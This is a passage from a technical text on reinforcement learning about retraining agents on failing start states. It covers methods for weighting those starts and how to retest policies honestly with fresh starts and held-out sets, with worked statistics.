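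The adversarial scores are weaker evidence that retraining fixed the agents than they appear. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, and Wang and Liu do not say whether they ran it again on the retrained agents. If they reused the ten kitchens the attack had found for each original agent, the retrained agent had already trained on five of them. Even a new run would search for weaknesses in the same way, so a different search method might find kitchens where the agents score lower.

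The score of 247.8 is an average over ten altered kitchens and five agents, not a worst case, so it could include some kitchens where an agent scores almost nothing. The score after random changes is more convincing, because the test used 40 random kitchens and training used only five.

### Testing during training

Developers can also test the policy at regular intervals during training and add the starts where it fails to the training starts. Eniser, Lin and colleagues did this in six simple games and driving tasks in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. Before training, they generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of starts in which one start was easier than the other. They then tested the policy after every 2% of training. If it did worse from the easier start in all $N$ paired runs, they counted that start as a bug and added it to the training starts.

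Repeating the test more times reduces the number of false bugs. If a policy does equally well from both starts and ties are impossible, the easier start will look worse in all $N$ runs by chance with probability $1/2^N$. With 1,000 such pairs, five runs would produce about 31 false bugs and ten runs about one.

Training episodes began from a bug with probability $\alpha(1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures how much the reward had been changing from one episode to the next. In five of the six tasks $\alpha$ was 0.5, so at most half of the episodes started from bugs. If rewards changed by an average of 20% of the highest recent reward, the share fell to 40%. Training started more often from bugs that had turned up in several tests.

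Eniser and colleagues compared policies with similar average rewards, using five training runs per method. Training on bugs led to clearly fewer bugs than ordinary training in Lunar Lander and a motorway task, slightly fewer in two grid tasks, and mixed results in a road-junction task and a two-legged walking task. In the junction task, one group of fairly high-scoring policies had more bugs than with ordinary training. Training on bugs also produced slightly fewer high-scoring policies overall. The researchers suspect that in hard tasks, training on bugs makes the policy lose its ability to handle ordinary starts, and training on those starts brings the bugs back.

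They counted bugs in the same pool of pairs that supplied the training starts and describe no separate test pool, so a policy that had memorized the pool would look repaired. They warn that such overfitting can occur when a task has few bugs, and they lowered $\alpha$ to 0.35 in one task for that reason.

### Choosing which starts need the most training

Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, decide how often to use each start from its measured score. They divide the possible starts into regions and run the policy repeatedly from one representative of each. If $E$ is the region's score on a scale from 0 to 1, training then starts there in proportion to its usual probability times

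$$1 - E + 0.2.$$

The 0.2 ensures that the policy still trains on starts it already handles well. If 95 of 100 equally likely regions score 0.95 and the other five score 0.10, the weak regions' share of training starts rises from 5% to about 19%.

They tested this in Racetrack, where a car has to cross a grid without hitting a wall and its controls sometimes fail. Each map cell was one region. Training ran for 110,000 episodes, with an evaluation every 10,000 episodes after the first 10,000. The variance of the return across starting cells was up to about 40% lower than with ordinary deep Q-learning, and the average was slightly higher. With a different network design, results from starts in dead ends clearly improved on one map, but the average over that map hardly changed and so didn't reveal the benefit.

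These results have two weaknesses. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs, not a typical one. It also gives each method the same number of training episodes but doesn't count the episodes used for evaluation. Estimating a success rate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence can take about 740 episodes from a single start. On a map with 200 starting cells, evaluating all of them ten times could therefore use more than ten times as many episodes as training.

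The method also needs starts that already cover much of the state space. In *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, Müller (2022) removed that requirement by saving states the policy visits and using them as additional starts.

Weighting starts by low scores, like searching for the lowest return, can waste training on starts from which no policy can do well. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, therefore weight starts by estimated shortfall, which is how far the agent scores below the best score that any earlier version achieved from a nearby state. On a map with a narrow alley where control failures made some crashes unavoidable, weighting by low scores put too much training into the alley. Weighting by shortfall put less training there and led to a higher success rate from the ordinary starts.

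On another map, their policy reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states. The averages in the paper's main comparisons leave out training runs that never found the goal, so they overstate the performance a developer should expect from a single run. Scherer (2025) notes that the method had so far been shown to work only in tasks with discrete states.

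A cheaper signal is how soon an episode ends. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, train an agent to cross a narrow bridge between lava pits. Training starts come from expert demonstrations, and a start gets more weight if the last episode from it was short. In a task with a limit of 500 steps, an episode of 50 steps gives a weight of 0.9 and one of 450 steps gives 0.1. (The signal is only useful if short episodes mostly mean failure. A start right next to the goal could also produce one.)

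Over 25 random seeds and 300,000 training steps, this method matched or beat others that had 15 times as much expert data, whether tested from the usual starts or a different set. Drawing starts uniformly from the demonstrations was much slower, so adding more starts wasn't enough by itself. Weighting starts by how dangerous they were for a random policy, and keeping those weights fixed, worked even better early on, but the agent later became less robust. The dangerous starts had changed as the agent learned. Mehra and colleagues tested only this one maze and report scores only in charts.

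### The retest

After retraining, the tester should:

1. Repeat the original average test, with the same distribution $\rho$.
2. Draw fresh starts, including some from the region that used to fail.
3. Run a new search against the new policy.
4. Report the starts used for retraining separately, and leave them out of every estimate.

Suppose a developer finds ten failing starts in policy A's strip and retrains A on them. The table shows four policies that might result. A start passes if it scores at least 0.80.

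| Result of retraining | The ten known starts | Average score (0.931 before) | Fresh starts in the old strip | Lowest score anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip repaired, 0.85 from every start | All pass | 0.850 | All pass | 0.85 |
| Half the strip repaired | All pass | 0.941 | Half fail | 0 |
| Strip repaired, new one of equal width | All pass | 0.931 | All pass | 0 |
| Full repair | All pass | 0.950 | All pass | 0.95 |

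All four policies pass from the ten known starts, so a tester can't use those results to distinguish a full repair from the other three outcomes. The known starts are still worth running, because a failure from any of them would mean the repair hadn't worked.

The policy that scores 0.85 everywhere raises the worst-case score from 0 to 0.85 but lowers the average by 0.08, so it is worse for a user who rarely starts in the old strip. Evaluators would miss this drop if they didn't repeat the original average test. Running the old and new policies from the same saved starts makes such a drop easier to detect, as long as none of those starts were used in training.

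Without fresh starts, the tester doesn't notice that the strip is only half repaired, and the higher average looks encouraging. The remaining failures cover 1% of all starts, so the tester needs 299 random starts for a 95% chance of hitting one. Five fresh starts from inside the old strip give a 97% chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example from network traffic. If developers tune a method on one rush-hour pattern, they need to run the final test on different rush-hour patterns, not the same one with a new random seed.

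Without a new search, the tester can easily miss a failure that has moved, because the average is exactly the same and the policy now does fine on the old strip. Rerunning the old adversarial starts doesn't replace a new search, because they were chosen for the old policy. Wang and Liu tested agents in kitchens that had been altered to target a different agent. These kitchens did more harm than random changes but less than kitchens designed for the agent under test. The new search should have at least as large a budget as the old one. If it uses a learned failure predictor, the predictor should also be trained on records from the retraining, since the new policy may fail in new ways.

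Counting repaired starts as evidence makes the statistics look stronger than they are. If a policy passes from 500 repaired starts and 100 fresh ones, a tester who pools them would claim at 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of starts fail. At the same confidence, the fresh starts alone support only the weaker claim that at most about 3% fail.

A set of starts is also no longer fresh once a developer retrains on its failures. Suppose a developer repeats the cycle up to ten times, each time with 299 new random starts, and stops as soon as a policy passes from all of them. If every version has a true failure rate of 1%, each has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 40%. The tester can guard against this by holding back a final set of starts until the retraining is over. Otherwise, each of the ten rounds would need 528 starts without a failure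 to keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%.
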